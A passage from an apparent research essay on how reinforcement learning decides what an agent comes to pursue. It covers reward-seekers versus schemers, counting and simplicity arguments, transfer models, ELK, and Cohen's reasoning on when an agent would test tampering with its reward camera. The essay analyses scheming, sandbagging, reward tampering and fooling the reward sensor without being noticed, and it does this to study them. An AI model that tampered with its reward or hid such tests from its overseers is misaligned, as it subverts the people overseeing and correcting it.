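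The method can also compare versions of the proximal model. An agent might want a high reward number in the log files, which record the reward but do not affect training. As long as passing tests is the best way to raise that number, this motive is as fit as wanting the reward that training uses. If the agent learns to edit the logs directly, it gains no influence by doing so, and training stops favouring the motive. As with the sheet of paper in front of the camera, the two motives lead to the same reward until the agent tampers with something.

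Several motivations can be maximally fit, so something other than fitness has to determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris call all such factors together an implicit prior, and they list considerations that point in different directions.

| Consideration | What it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Motives close to those of the model before reinforcement learning | Training may never try out the behavior that would earn more |
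| Simplicity | Reward-seekers and schemers over mixtures | One goal covers every context and may need fewer parameters |
| Counting | Schemers over reward-seekers | A great many long-term goals lead to scheming |
| Speed | Mixtures over both, and reward-seekers over schemers | Narrow habits and direct goals need less reasoning |
| Disuse | Reward-seekers over schemers | Training never exercises the schemer's reasons for withholding effort |
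| Salience | Intended motives | Developers describe these motives to the model in text |

Simplicity is one of six entries, and it does not distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that people who invoke simplicity usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, not of the whole arrangement of weights involved in pursuing it. But the Oxford group's prior over functions applies to everything the network computes.

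They also do not expect training to find the fittest motivation. Many current models finish reinforcement learning without attempting some cheats that would have been rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which the hypothesis that best fits the evidence can still end up less probable than one with a much higher prior.

Developers also select models by means other than reward. They test a model before release and may retrain it if they dislike the results. For example, they might honestly offer it high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a model that wants to be deployed would decline. Such testing favours the motives that developers intend, but it can also favour competent schemers if it fails to catch them.

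Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be a main influence on the motives of powerful AI systems. Mallen agreed in a May 2026 clarification, writing that reflection and deliberation might turn out to be the dominant cause of AI motivations, though he still considers the model quite predictive in the short to medium term. He also expects systems that share memory and learn after deployment to develop motives through something like cultural evolution. The original essay already included the caveat that strong path dependence would make the model much less useful, because a single picture of a training episode cannot represent a long chain of updates that each depend on the last.

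### What the counting argument needs

The counting argument has drawn the most criticism of the considerations in the table. A model needs a fairly specific goal to pursue what developers reward, but a schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it wants them in the long run and sees that performing well now will help. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and the argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer.

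Carlsmith gives this some weight but does not accept the inference as it stands, because the inference treats every individual model as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have gone to a Mexican one because he prefers Mexican food.

He also gives an invented example in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities, 100 extra steps would offset that ratio, and he estimates that a very large training run may take over a million. But extra steps remove schemers only if something about a schemer lowers its reward or counts against it in some other way during training.

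*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. The assumption implies that neural networks never generalize, since nearly all the functions that fit a training set do no better than chance on new examples. The essay reproduces an experiment in which SGD reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples. Nearby solutions also fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%.

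A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's essay similarly argued that a counting argument is invalid unless it rests on the network's actual prior. Some defenders of counting accept this. They say that one should count parameter settings rather than functions or goals, and that nobody yet understands parameter space well enough to do it. The prior over functions is such a count, and the Oxford group estimated it for small networks. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for schemers, and the number of goals a schemer might have is weak evidence of how much parameter space schemers occupy.

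### How reward can amplify a small lead

So far the comparison with Bayes' rule suggests that a tie in reward leaves the prior odds as they were. Reinforcement learning does not work quite like that. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* analyses an agent that chooses among a few options, each with a numerical score that determines how often the agent picks it. The higher the score, the likelier the option. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each option's score changes at a rate of

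probability of the option × (its reward − the average reward).

Two options with the same reward have the same second factor, but the more common one has a larger first factor. Its score therefore rises faster, which makes it even more common. Geodesic proves that if both options earn the highest reward and a third earns less, the ratio of the more common option's probability to that of the other top option keeps growing.

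Suppose an agent starts out pursuing the camera's reading in 2% of its attempts, the box's number in 1%, and neither in the rest. Pursuing either one earns a reward of 1, and pursuing neither earns nothing. By the time only 1% of attempts fail, the agent pursues the camera's reading in about 97% of them and the box's number in about 2%. The ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 50:1, or from one bit to more than five and a half bits. Under Bayes' rule it would have stayed at 2:1.

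A difference in reward can overturn such a lead. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always works. If the cheat is rare at first, the agent learns to make honest attempts, then switches to cheating with enough training. Mallen and Shlegeris say that stronger selection eventually outweighs the influence of pretraining. That is true here because the rewards differ, but selection strengthens that influence when the rewards are equal.

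Real training also estimates these updates from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's small-batch simulations, two options started out equally likely and equally rewarded, but different runs often ended up favoring different ones, because whichever option the agent happened to try more often at first became more likely than the other.

The starting probabilities need not depend on simplicity. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) suggests that a model may at first seek reward for every copy of itself, because its training text refers to an AI system in the singular, by name. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) proposes using this dependence. It observes that reward constrains what a model does far more tightly than why the model does it, so developers may be able to influence which motives a model tries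 out without preventing it from getting high reward.

Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced this kind of selection in a language model. They first taught the model a mixture of two ways of answering, labelled Alice and Bob, and then rewarded correct answers on one of two sets of questions. When they trained on Bob's set, accuracy rose there and fell to 0% on the other set, although both contained the same underlying questions. The model's probability of answering in Bob's way approached 1. The model still had the knowledge it needed, but training had selected a policy that did not use it on the other set. Because the researchers built the mixture deliberately, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training starts from one.

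### A toy model of reward-seeking

Geodesic's examples involve a single task, whereas developers train language models on many. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a slightly larger model to ask when training on many tasks, or environments, produces a reward-seeker. It sorts an agent's attempts into those that include reasoning about how to get reward and those that do not. In each environment,

expected reward = p·S + (1 − p)·L,

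where p is the chance that an attempt includes reward-seeking reasoning, S is the average reward for attempts that include it, and L is the average reward for attempts that do not. L measures a local skill, such as a set of habits that work in that environment.

Training changes p, S and L. The pressure on the log-odds of p is p(1 − p)(S − L), so reward-seeking becomes more common only while it earns more reward than the local skill, and it spreads slowly when it is rare. S improves faster when the agent reasons about reward more often, and L improves faster when it does so less often. Either skill can eventually reach the maximum, so an agent can learn to perform perfectly without ever thinking about reward.

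In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat the local skill in two ways. It can start with a higher reward and stay ahead, provided the local skill doesn't improve too quickly. It can also start without an advantage and improve fast enough to overtake the local skill.

With more environments, the outcome depends on transfer, which is how much an update in one environment changes the agent's behavior in the others. If there are n similar environments and a fraction c of each update's effect carries over to each of the others, the agent's behavior in each environment is pushed 1 + (n − 1)c times as hard as it would be by training in that environment alone.

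Suppose reward-seeking always earns full reward (S = 1) and the local skill starts at L = 0.5. The agent reasons about reward in 1% of attempts. Half of every update to reward-seeking carries over to every other environment, while local skills do not transfer. Both learn at the same basic rate.

With only one environment, the local skill catches up before reward-seeking spreads. When L reaches 0.99, p has risen only from 1% to 1.06%. With 30 environments, p is about 6.5% at the same point. With 40, reward-seeking accounts for half of all attempts by the time L reaches 0.98, and it keeps rising because the agent practises its local skills less and less. With 100 environments, it reaches half when L is only 0.79.

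If local skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, additional environments speed up both by the same factor. p is then still only 1.06% when L reaches 0.99, regardless of the number of environments. That number matters here only because reward-seeking transfers better than the skills it competes with.

In this example, the tipping point is about 36 environments if reward-seeking starts at 1%, and about 360 if it starts at 0.1%. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relationship, roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. A lower prior therefore means that reward-seeking needs more varied training to take over, but does not by itself rule that out.

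The post also simulates up to 10,000 different environments, with less transfer between environments that are less alike. More variety again favours reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. The critical numbers of environments in these simulations mean little in themselves, because the author rescaled the distances between environments to keep the results in a convenient range.

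### Transfer as a substitute for simplicity

In the toy model, the general motive prevails because every environment reinforces it, while each narrow motive is reinforced only in its own environment. The model includes no measure of complexity. An observer might still conclude that training favors short descriptions, because an agent with one general motive looks simpler than an agent with a hundred narrow ones.

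Mallen and Shlegeris give the same reason for doubting that agents will end up with very fragmented motives. Whenever an agent has no suitable habit for a new environment but knows what would earn reward there, training strengthens the general motive. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each document. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) lists repeated reinforcement as one possible reason for expecting a single goal across contexts, along with regularization and Occam's razor.

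These explanations make different predictions. If the network's architecture sets a preference for short programs, changing the mix of training tasks should not affect it. If the apparent preference comes from repeated reinforcement, a long, complicated motive that works in a hundred environments can beat a short one that works in two, and reducing the variety of tasks should weaken the advantage of general motives. Mallen and Shlegeris think it quite possible that developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each kind would be enough.

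Brown and Young (2026) provide some experimental evidence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of the agents on a second target. They then placed each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first, for 276 different pairs. When the two training targets shared a feature, such as colour, agents valued that feature more than if only the second target had it. They also valued the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

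This result would be expected from repeated reinforcement, since the shared feature already earns the reward and leaves little pressure to learn another. Brown and Young could also predict many of the agents' choices with a model in which reward adjusts just a few hidden quantities. But reward did not fully explain the choices, because shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, which agrees with earlier findings about the bias of image networks. The tasks also came one after another, whereas *Physics of RL* assumes the agent trains on all of them at once.

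Generality does not by itself favour the proximal model. Suppose a hundred rooms share one kind of reward signal, but each has a different box that displays something the room's designers care about. A wish to raise the number on the first box helps in only one room. A wish for a high reward signal helps in all of them, but so does a wish to do whatever each room's designers want. Repeated reinforcement therefore favours the proximal model over the hundred separate distal models, but not over the general distal model, unless flaws in the reward make the two earn different amounts.

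### Assumptions and objections

*Physics of RL* calls several of its toy model's assumptions unrealistic. The model assumes that each attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not at all, and that the effects of transfer add up. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help the agent when it does think about reward, though in practice it probably would. The paper predicts that correcting this last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to learn, because reward-seeking would then benefit from every local skill.

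The case for reward-seeking depends most on how well it transfers, and there is little evidence on this. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models on four games with built-in loopholes, including one that let them tamper with their reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, and the strategies transferred to other games in "structured but limited ways". In the toy model, this means c is above zero for at least some pairs of tasks, but the outcome depends on whether c is larger for reward-seeking than for ordinary skills.

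One reader objected that the model includes no penalty for learning or using a skill. If reward-seeking works only because the agent already has the relevant local skill, the extra reasoning may not justify the penalty, and it would be better to improve the local skill further. If reward-seeking makes many separate skills unnecessary, a penalty would favor it instead. The same reader observed that reward-seeking is not the only skill that transfers, since arithmetic also helps in many environments. The author agreed and guessed that most abstract reasoning skills also transfer widely. The numerical case above could therefore describe the spread of arithmetic equally well, if arithmetic starts out rare and raises reward.

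Another reader argued that the model's idea of reward-seeking combines two separate questions, whether an agent plans ahead and whether it treats the process that produces its reward as part of the world it can change. An agent whose reward measures a user's step count can plan far ahead to raise that count without considering that it could alter the measurement. Another agent might alter its reward by accident during trial and error and learn to do it again without any planning.

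Earlier in the exchange, the author told the same reader that the model does not specify how an agent thinks about reward. The agent may ask what the grader wants, what will change its weights, or what number a particular memory location holds. These are different reward hypotheses, but all of them count towards p in the model. The model could correctly predict that varied training produces agents that think about reward without predicting whether those agents would hold up the sheet of paper.

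Observations of real models have the same limitation. OpenAI reports that one model became more sensitive to the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning went on. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes that researchers could not tell whether a real model that reasons about reward wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

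## How each measure ranks the two explanations, and by how much

Whether the box or the camera gives the simpler explanation of reward depends on the measure of simplicity and on what the agent already knows. The agent's existing knowledge can reduce the number of bits needed to specify the camera explanation from around a million to almost none.

### An agent that has seen only chess

Cohen's clearest example of a prior that strongly favours the distal model is a chess program. On Hear This Idea, he compared two explanations such a program could have for its rewards. One is that reward comes from winning at chess. The other is that a computer on a planet called Earth is simulating a game of chess, and reward comes when the computer evaluates the game as won. If the program has only seen chess positions, the second explanation has to describe a whole world that nothing else in its experience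 requires.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the rules of chess and the reward for winning take 5,000 bits to state, and that Earth, the computer and the right memory cell take another million. A 2^-K prior then makes the chess explanation 2^1,000,000 times as probable as the other, a number with about 300,000 digits. No amount of future reward could make up for that difference. The program would also struggle to test which explanation is true, because it can only move pieces, and Cohen found it hard to imagine pawn moves that would send a message to the people watching. He accepts that the program would learn the truth if it somehow made the computer's verdict differ from the real result.

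This ranking depends more on running time than it seems to. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program could state the laws of physics, simulate a universe until it contains a chess computer, and read off the memory cell. Specifying the laws and the cell's location might take only a few thousand bits, which would remove most of the gap. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, in which an unlimited search for the shortest program finds a simulated universe whose inhabitants scheme to control the output. He gives such arguments little weight. No network could simulate a universe in a forward pass, so Cohen's ranking is more likely to hold for a network than for an ideal Solomonoff predictor.

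### What the camera costs once the agent knows about cameras

Few economically useful jobs are as isolated from the world as chess. Suppose an agent works in the room with the box and models the furniture and the people, but knows nothing about electronics. To state the proximal model, it has to add a description of the camera, the wire and the software, which might take 3,000 bits. An agent that repairs computers already models all of these, so it can specify "the number on the box" in 40 bits and "the number the camera reads" in 50. The distal model's lead then falls to ten bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1.

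These figures are invented too, but the direction of the change follows from the chain rule. Cohen expects most advanced agents to resemble the second one, because developers can build on a pretrained world model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, also measures the complexity of a goal given a good world model, on the grounds that aligned and deceptive models both need one to perform well.

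Hubinger nevertheless thinks that a model would probably not care about the reward signal itself. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he argued that the signal is usually complex to specify in terms of the agent's environment, and that a simpler goal would refer to things the model already represents, such as humans. He also pointed out that "the reward signal" could mean several things, including the mathematical value of the reward function and the state of certain transistors. His argument favours the distal model, but less strongly if the agent's work requires it to represent its own hardware.

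The ranking also depends on what the designers care about. With the magic box, their aim is unusually easy to describe because it is just one number on a display. If a person types in a score instead, "the number this person types" might take 50 bits to describe, and "what this person would approve of if fully informed" might take 70. The proximal model is then favored by 20 bits, or about a million to one.

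Mistakes in the reward also favor the proximal model. If the camera misreads the box once in a million steps, the proximal model explains the odd reward without any change. The distal model needs about 20 extra bits to specify which step went wrong, plus more to specify the wrong number. A single mistake can therefore cancel a ten-bit lead for the distal model, unless the agent treats the mistake as noise.

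### Speed can favour either explanation

Levin's measure adds one bit for each doubling of the running time. Suppose the agent receives the camera's picture among its observations, and reading a number off the picture takes a thousand steps. Suppose also that working out what the box really shows takes a million, because the agent has to consider whether something is blocking the view and infer the hidden number from other evidence. The proximal model needs no such inference, so it runs a thousand times faster and leads by about ten bits.

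Planning can reverse this ranking. An agent with a coarse distal model predicts a plan's reward in a thousand steps, by estimating how good the world would become. An agent with a detailed proximal model also simulates the light, the lens and the digit-recognition software, which takes a million steps, so the distal model leads by ten bits.

That lead is fragile, because the agent can take a shortcut in the proximal model and assume that the camera's number equals the box's number unless something is in the way. If checking for an obstruction takes as long as estimating the box's number, the check doubles the running time, and the distal model leads by only one bit.

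Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make a closely related comparison in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine a vault that holds a diamond, a network that predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a second network, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers from what the predictor has inferred about the vault. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters answer every training question identically if people label all the examples correctly. With even one labelling mistake, the human simulator fits better, just as the proximal model does when the camera misreads. Because the paper compares ways of answering questions, its results apply to reward hypotheses only by analogy.

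A penalty on complexity may stop favouring the direct translator as the predictor grows. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person understands the world, but the size of that model is fixed. The translator only has to locate the relevant facts inside the predictor, which may take a longer description when the predictor is larger. If the predictor represents the vault atom by atom, for example, the translator would need a long definition of "diamond".

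Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on computation time more promising. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, but the simulator has to infer a person's beliefs from the video even for a single question. Translation can reduce length by at most the size of the human model, but the time it can save has no fixed limit, because the simulated person can face harder and harder inference problems. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy enough that simulating a person takes little computation.

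Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing the reporter for relying on anything the predictor computes late. When a robber takes the diamond, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft happens, while the simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the video will reveal it. A competent robber reverses this order by first making the camera show a safe diamond forever. It is then certain that no viewer will notice a theft, but it may still be uncertain whether one will happen. They search for any case that defeats a proposal, so these examples show that the rankings can reverse but are little evidence of how often they would.

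### Sensitivity depends on how each quantity appears in the input

Suppose a network uses a list of bits to predict whether the reward will be high. One bit records the state of the box, perhaps because a written log mentions it. Seven others are noisy pixels from the camera, and their majority vote gives the best estimate of the camera's reading. Copying the box bit is less sensitive than taking the majority of the seven pixels (1 against about 2.2), so a bias towards low sensitivity favours the distal model.

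Now suppose the log contains the camera's reading, and the network has to infer the state of the box from seven clues by majority vote. The sensitivities are swapped and the bias favours the proximal model, even though the box, the camera and the two hypotheses are unchanged. In a language model, this bias would probably favour whichever quantity is given explicitly in the text.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses helping the direct translator by rewarding reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. If honest reporters do respond more, networks' usual bias toward low sensitivity would disfavor them. The page also describes how a reporter could cheat by using the predictor's state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary a great deal without tracking what happened in the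 vault.

Frequency has a similar weakness. Reward is a linear function of either number, so neither explanation is more jagged. But if the box's number reaches the network on a scale from 0 to 100 and the camera's on a scale from 0 to 1, the same rise in reward takes a hundred times as large a change in the box's input, so the distal model counts as varying more slowly. Swapping the two scales would reverse the ranking. The entropy of the outputs usually can't separate the explanations, because two rules that predict each reward equally often have the same entropy.

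The table gathers these cases. All of its settings are invented, and the leads follow from them.

| Measure | Case | Favours | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | The agent has seen only chess | Distal | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Program length | The agent models the room but not electronics | Distal | About 3,000 bits |
| Program length, given a full world model | Box 40 bits, camera 50 | Distal | 10 bits |
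| Program length, given a full world model | Typed score 50 bits, informed approval 70 | Proximal | 20 bits |
| Running time | The agent reads a number off a picture | Proximal | 10 bits |
| Running time | The agent plans with a coarse model | Distal | 10 bits, or 1 with the shortcut |
| Network depth | Both explanations fit into a forward pass | Neither | None |
| Sensitivity | Box is one input bit, camera is seven | Distal | 1 against 2.2 |
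| Sensitivity | Camera is one input bit, box is seven | Proximal | 1 against 2.2 |
| Frequency | Box on a scale to 100, camera on a scale to 1 | Distal | 100 times slower |
| Output entropy | Box and camera take each value equally often | Neither | None |

The leads in bits convert directly into odds if training follows the matching kind of prior. For the other rows, no one has measured how a lead converts into odds in a large network. Random networks of the size the Oxford group studied compute sensitive functions less often, but we can't infer from this how much less likely a language model is to learn a rule with a sensitivity of 2.2 than one with a sensitivity of 1.

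### How many bits a goal can take

Hubinger's talk offers a way to estimate the size of these gaps. He divides the description of a model into three parts:

total complexity = world model + optimizer + goal.

The optimizer is the procedure that finds plans, and the goal is what the plans aim at. He argues that every model that performs well on a hard enough task needs nearly the same world model and optimizer, so only the goals need comparing. If the shared parts take a billion bits and the goals take 40 and 50, the prior odds are still 2^10, because the billion bits cancel.

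Hubinger calls the split a convenient picture and doubts that real models will look like it. Carlsmith adds that the other parts may differ too, since a schemer's extra reasoning could need its own parameters. The proximal model may also need more than a different goal. An agent that tries to control the camera's reading might have to track what the camera can see, while an agent with a coarse distal model could leave this out.

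On this view, a goal can contain a pointer, a short instruction that picks out something already in the world model, so it does not have to describe the camera again. Carlsmith asks why it should take more parameters to point at a complicated concept than at a simple one. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. Once a model has learned both concepts, pursuing *wabi-sabi* may take no more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

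The model might store its concepts in something like a database, with simpler concepts at lower addresses. In Carlsmith's illustration, the goal the developers specified is at address 12,634 and reward is at address 35,364. Written in binary, the addresses have 14 and 16 digits, and this two-bit difference would favor the developers' goal by only 4 to 1. Carlsmith warns against taking the database literally.

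Carlsmith then estimates an upper limit on how many extra parameters a model needs to point to an average concept instead of the simplest one. If a world model contains 2^50 concepts (about 10^15) that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to give each a different label, so with efficient labels the average pointer takes at most 50 bits. If each parameter stores one bit, that is at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith concludes that differences in simplicity between goals may be very small.

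Carlsmith was comparing the goals of schemers with those of other models that earn full reward, so applying his limit to the distal and proximal models extends his argument. The extension works best if each reward hypothesis amounts to pointing at a single concept. "The number that the camera reads" may need separate pointers to the number, the camera and the relation between them, which would raise the limit to 150 bits. The limit also applies only to the average label length, and an efficient code can give an unusual concept a label longer than 50 bits.

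How much a 50-bit difference matters depends on why training favours simple models. If it favours them because they leave more parameters free for other tasks, 50 parameters out of a trillion will make no noticeable difference to reward. If training follows a true 2^-K prior, the size of the rest of the network is irrelevant. A 50-bit difference then makes the shorter explanation about 10^15 times as probable as the longer one, so even a million training runs would almost certainly all end with the shorter one.

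A real network could fall anywhere between these extremes. If the exponent in the simplicity-bias bound were half as large, the same 50 bits would count as 25. If each of the 50 parameters had to lie within a sixteenth of its range, the allowed values would fill one part in 2^200 of parameter space, which counts as 200 bits. Hubinger was similarly unsure of the size of the gap between deceptive and non-deceptive models. He said that developers who start "10 bits underwater" might make up the gap with a modest change, such as training several models and combining them, but that a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamental redesign of training.

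Carlsmith raises another doubt about applying a simplicity bias to goals. Networks may be biased toward simple functions because patterns in the world tend to be simple, but a goal does not have to match any pattern. A network's goals might still be biased toward simplicity, much as a person who denies moral facts can still prefer a simple morality. The doubt is weaker for a reward hypothesis that an agent holds as a belief, since a belief about the camera can be true or false.

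### How strong a prior must be to stop the test

Cohen's Assumption 3 allows the proximal model to be less probable than the distal one, as long as it remains worth testing. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the proximal model, G the extra reward it would gain by learning that the model is true, and C the reward it expects to lose by running the test. The test pays when

p × G > C.

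If the proximal model is d bits behind, p is roughly 2^-d, so the test pays as long as

d < log₂(G / C).

The gain G is proportional to how long the agent expects to act, so each doubling of that time raises the limit by one bit. If the agent gives up a tenth as much to run the test, the limit rises by about 3.3 bits.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.7 per step by pursuing the box's number and could get 1.0 by controlling the camera's reading. Holding up the sheet of paper reduces its reward by 0.1. If it cares only about the next five rewards and uses one step for the test, it can gain at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the proximal model's handicap is below log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. With a ten-bit handicap, that model has a probability of about 0.001, so the expected gain is 0.0012, far less than the 0.1 the agent loses by testing. Cohen gave a more extreme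 case on Hear This Idea, with odds of a billion to one and an agent that cares about five rewards.

If the same agent instead receives a reward every second for ten years, it receives about 315 million rewards, and learning that the proximal model is true would gain it about 95 million. The largest handicap at which testing is still worthwhile rises to about 30 bits, or odds of close to a billion to one. With the ten-bit handicap, the test has an expected gain of about 92,000, and the agent still gives up only 0.1 to run it. The prior that easily stopped the agent from testing in the first case therefore has no practical effect on its decision here.

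A 50-bit handicap would stop even the second agent from running the test. The test would be worthwhile only if the agent's horizon were more than ten million years, or if the test sacrificed less than a millionth as much reward. So although Carlsmith's limit is a very small share of a network's capacity, it is large enough to break Assumption 3 if training follows a true 2^-K prior and the distal model has the short pointer.

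Many reinforcement learning agents value later rewards less than earlier ones. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before it, the agent behaves roughly as if it had 100 steps left. The limit is then about eight bits, so the ten-bit handicap would be enough to prevent the test. Cohen proposes short horizons as a safety measure, though he attributes their effect to Assumption 4, because the test takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

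The agent may also learn which model is right without giving anything up to find out. If someone walks between the box and the camera, the reward will match the camera's reading instead of the number on the box, and an agent that gave the proximal model any probability above zero can update toward it. A strong prior therefore protects the distal model only as long as the two numbers match.

The same arithmetic applies to Cohen's suggestion that designers might make the proximal model longer, for example with a button that voids a reward. In the ten-year case, they would need to add about 20 bits to the existing ten, which a reference to the button might supply. But the agent could consider a model even closer to its own hardware, in which reward is whatever number enters a certain memory cell as a reward. That model mentions neither the button nor the camera, so complicating the steps before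 the memory cell does not make it longer.

A longer horizon does not always make testing more attractive. Suppose people might notice the sheet of paper and switch the agent off for good, with probability q. The agent would then lose 0.7 per step for the rest of its horizon, so the expected loss grows with the horizon, as the expected gain does. Over a long horizon, the test is worthwhile only if 0.3p is greater than 0.7q, so p, the probability of the proximal model, must be more than about 2.3 times q. If p is one in a thousand, q has to be below about one in 2,300. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. Here, that would have to be an experiment that people don't notice or don't mind.

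### Cohen's case for Assumption 3

In 2022 Cohen estimated how often each of his assumptions would fail for very advanced agents that plan over the long term and whose developers do not try to avoid the problem. He gave a 25% chance that Assumption 3 would fail for at least 35% of these agents, a 10% chance for at least 75%, and a 3% chance for at least 90%. He deliberately made the figures optimistic about human survival, so he probably thought failure less likely than they suggest. They are personal judgements, not measurements of any agent's prior.

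Cohen agrees that toy worlds like the chessboard can be useful, and one of his examples is AlphaTensor, which looks for better ways to multiply matrices. But someone has to notice that solving the toy problem would help in the real world. He argues that a very advanced agent could find such problems better than people, so operators with real-world aims would have little reason to confine it to a toy world. This is a good argument about general-purpose agents, but it doesn't establish how many bits separate the two models once an agent has a detailed picture of the world.

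Cohen tries to close that gap with an argument about dogmatism. A person would regard the proximal model as a reasonable hypothesis, and an agent that dismissed it without evidence would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too. Dogmatism seems to have made people less competent historically, so he expects advanced agents to be fairly free of it.

The argument is strongest against a broad bias. An agent that gave almost no weight to hypotheses about computer hardware would be bad at repairing computers, and training on repair jobs would tend to correct the bias. But an agent with a narrow bias could understand every way a camera can fail and still be certain that reward follows the box. It would lose no reward from that certainty as long as the two numbers agree. Cohen can fairly ask where such a narrow bias would come from, but general competence would not remove it.

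An agent can also assign long odds without being dogmatic. In the ten-year case, a probability of one in a trillion is low enough to prevent the test. A prior of 2^-K gives about those odds to a hypothesis that is 40 bits longer than its rival, and 40 bits is within Carlsmith's limit for one pointer. The agent would apply the same rule to every hypothesis, including those that make it good at its work.

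On Hear This Idea, Cohen defended the link between open-mindedness and competence with the example of an agent that has always found a star at the right-hand edge of a video game. When the star moves to the left, a capable agent tries whichever goal seems likelier, the star or the right-hand edge, and switches to the other if no reward comes. An agent already certain of the wrong goal would keep failing. The camera case is different because an agent certain of the distal model misses only the extra reward it could have gained by controlling the camera, and its designers would regard leaving the camera alone as success. If the designers select agents for what the box shows as well as for recorded reward, they may favour the closed-mindedness that Cohen expects competence to rule out.

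## Whether gradient descent or the trained network does the choosing

A bias towards simplicity can act at two points. During training, the architecture and gradient descent may favour some networks over others. This bias is called the training prior, and most of the evidence so far concerns it, including the finding that SGD picks functions in roughly the same proportions as random sampling. The trained network may also apply a bias of its own, the learned prior, when it weighs explanations of its context, which is the text or observations it has received so far. Its weights stay fixed while it does this.

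These two priors can differ. A short program can carry out Bayesian inference with a prior that favours long hypotheses, so training with a strict bias towards short programs could still produce a network biased towards complicated explanations.

Cohen and colleagues analyse an agent that learns about its goal from what it observes, so their argument depends mainly on the learned prior. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen (2022) responds to critics who doubt that trained agents would form hypotheses about reward at all. He describes an agent that is repeatedly placed in new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to work out early what brings reward in the current game, which means testing models of where reward comes from. A critic replied that people simply bring priors about what counts as success and update them for each game.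 Cohen considers this the same strategy, and he expects an agent that finds it useful in new games to consider it elsewhere too.

DeepMind has built something like this agent. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review in the journal Entropy, describes the company's Adaptive Agent, which trained on a vast range of generated tasks in a 3D world. When the reward signal is its only information about a new task, it adapts within a handful of attempts, about as fast as people do.

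This makes it likely that broadly capable agents will form reward hypotheses in context, but leaves open which ones. An agent trained on games may compare only explanations of reward from within the game, such as collecting coins or reaching a door, because no others ever helped it. Whether it also considers explanations involving the camera depends on where its learned prior comes from.

### How training on many tasks creates a prior

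Suppose a developer trains a sequence model, a network that predicts the next symbol, on many tasks. For each training sequence, the developer draws a task τ with probability ψ(τ) and then draws symbols from that task, without telling the model which task it is. Under the logarithmic score introduced earlier, the average loss is lowest when the model gives every sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) · p(x | τ),

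which is a mixture of all the tasks, weighted by how often they occur in training. To predict from this mixture one symbol at a time, the model has to follow Bayes' rule. It multiplies each task's weight by the probability the task gave to the symbols so far, and then averages the tasks' forecasts using the new weights. A task's share of the training data serves as its prior.

For example, let 90% of the training sequences come from a fair coin and 10% from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads, an ideal model gives the second coin a probability of 47% and predicts another head with a probability of about 74%. After ten heads, the probability of the second coin is 99%. The model started with odds of nine to one in favour of the fair coin, even though a run of heads has a much shorter description than a typical run of fair tosses, because the odds came from the training data and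 not from program length.

Genewein and colleagues review experiments in which real networks came close to this ideal. LSTMs trained on coin tosses matched the exact Bayesian forecasts on new coins, and their internal states tracked the number of heads and tails. Other networks learned to predict coins whose bias changes at unknown moments. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse on another, as does the exact Bayesian algorithm for the first pattern.

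The result holds only if the network can represent the mixture and training finds it. When the order of the data does not matter, a Bayesian predictor's current forecast should equal the average of its future forecasts, but in a test the review cites, large language models systematically violated this. Real language models are therefore at best roughly Bayesian.

### A preference for simplicity that comes from the data

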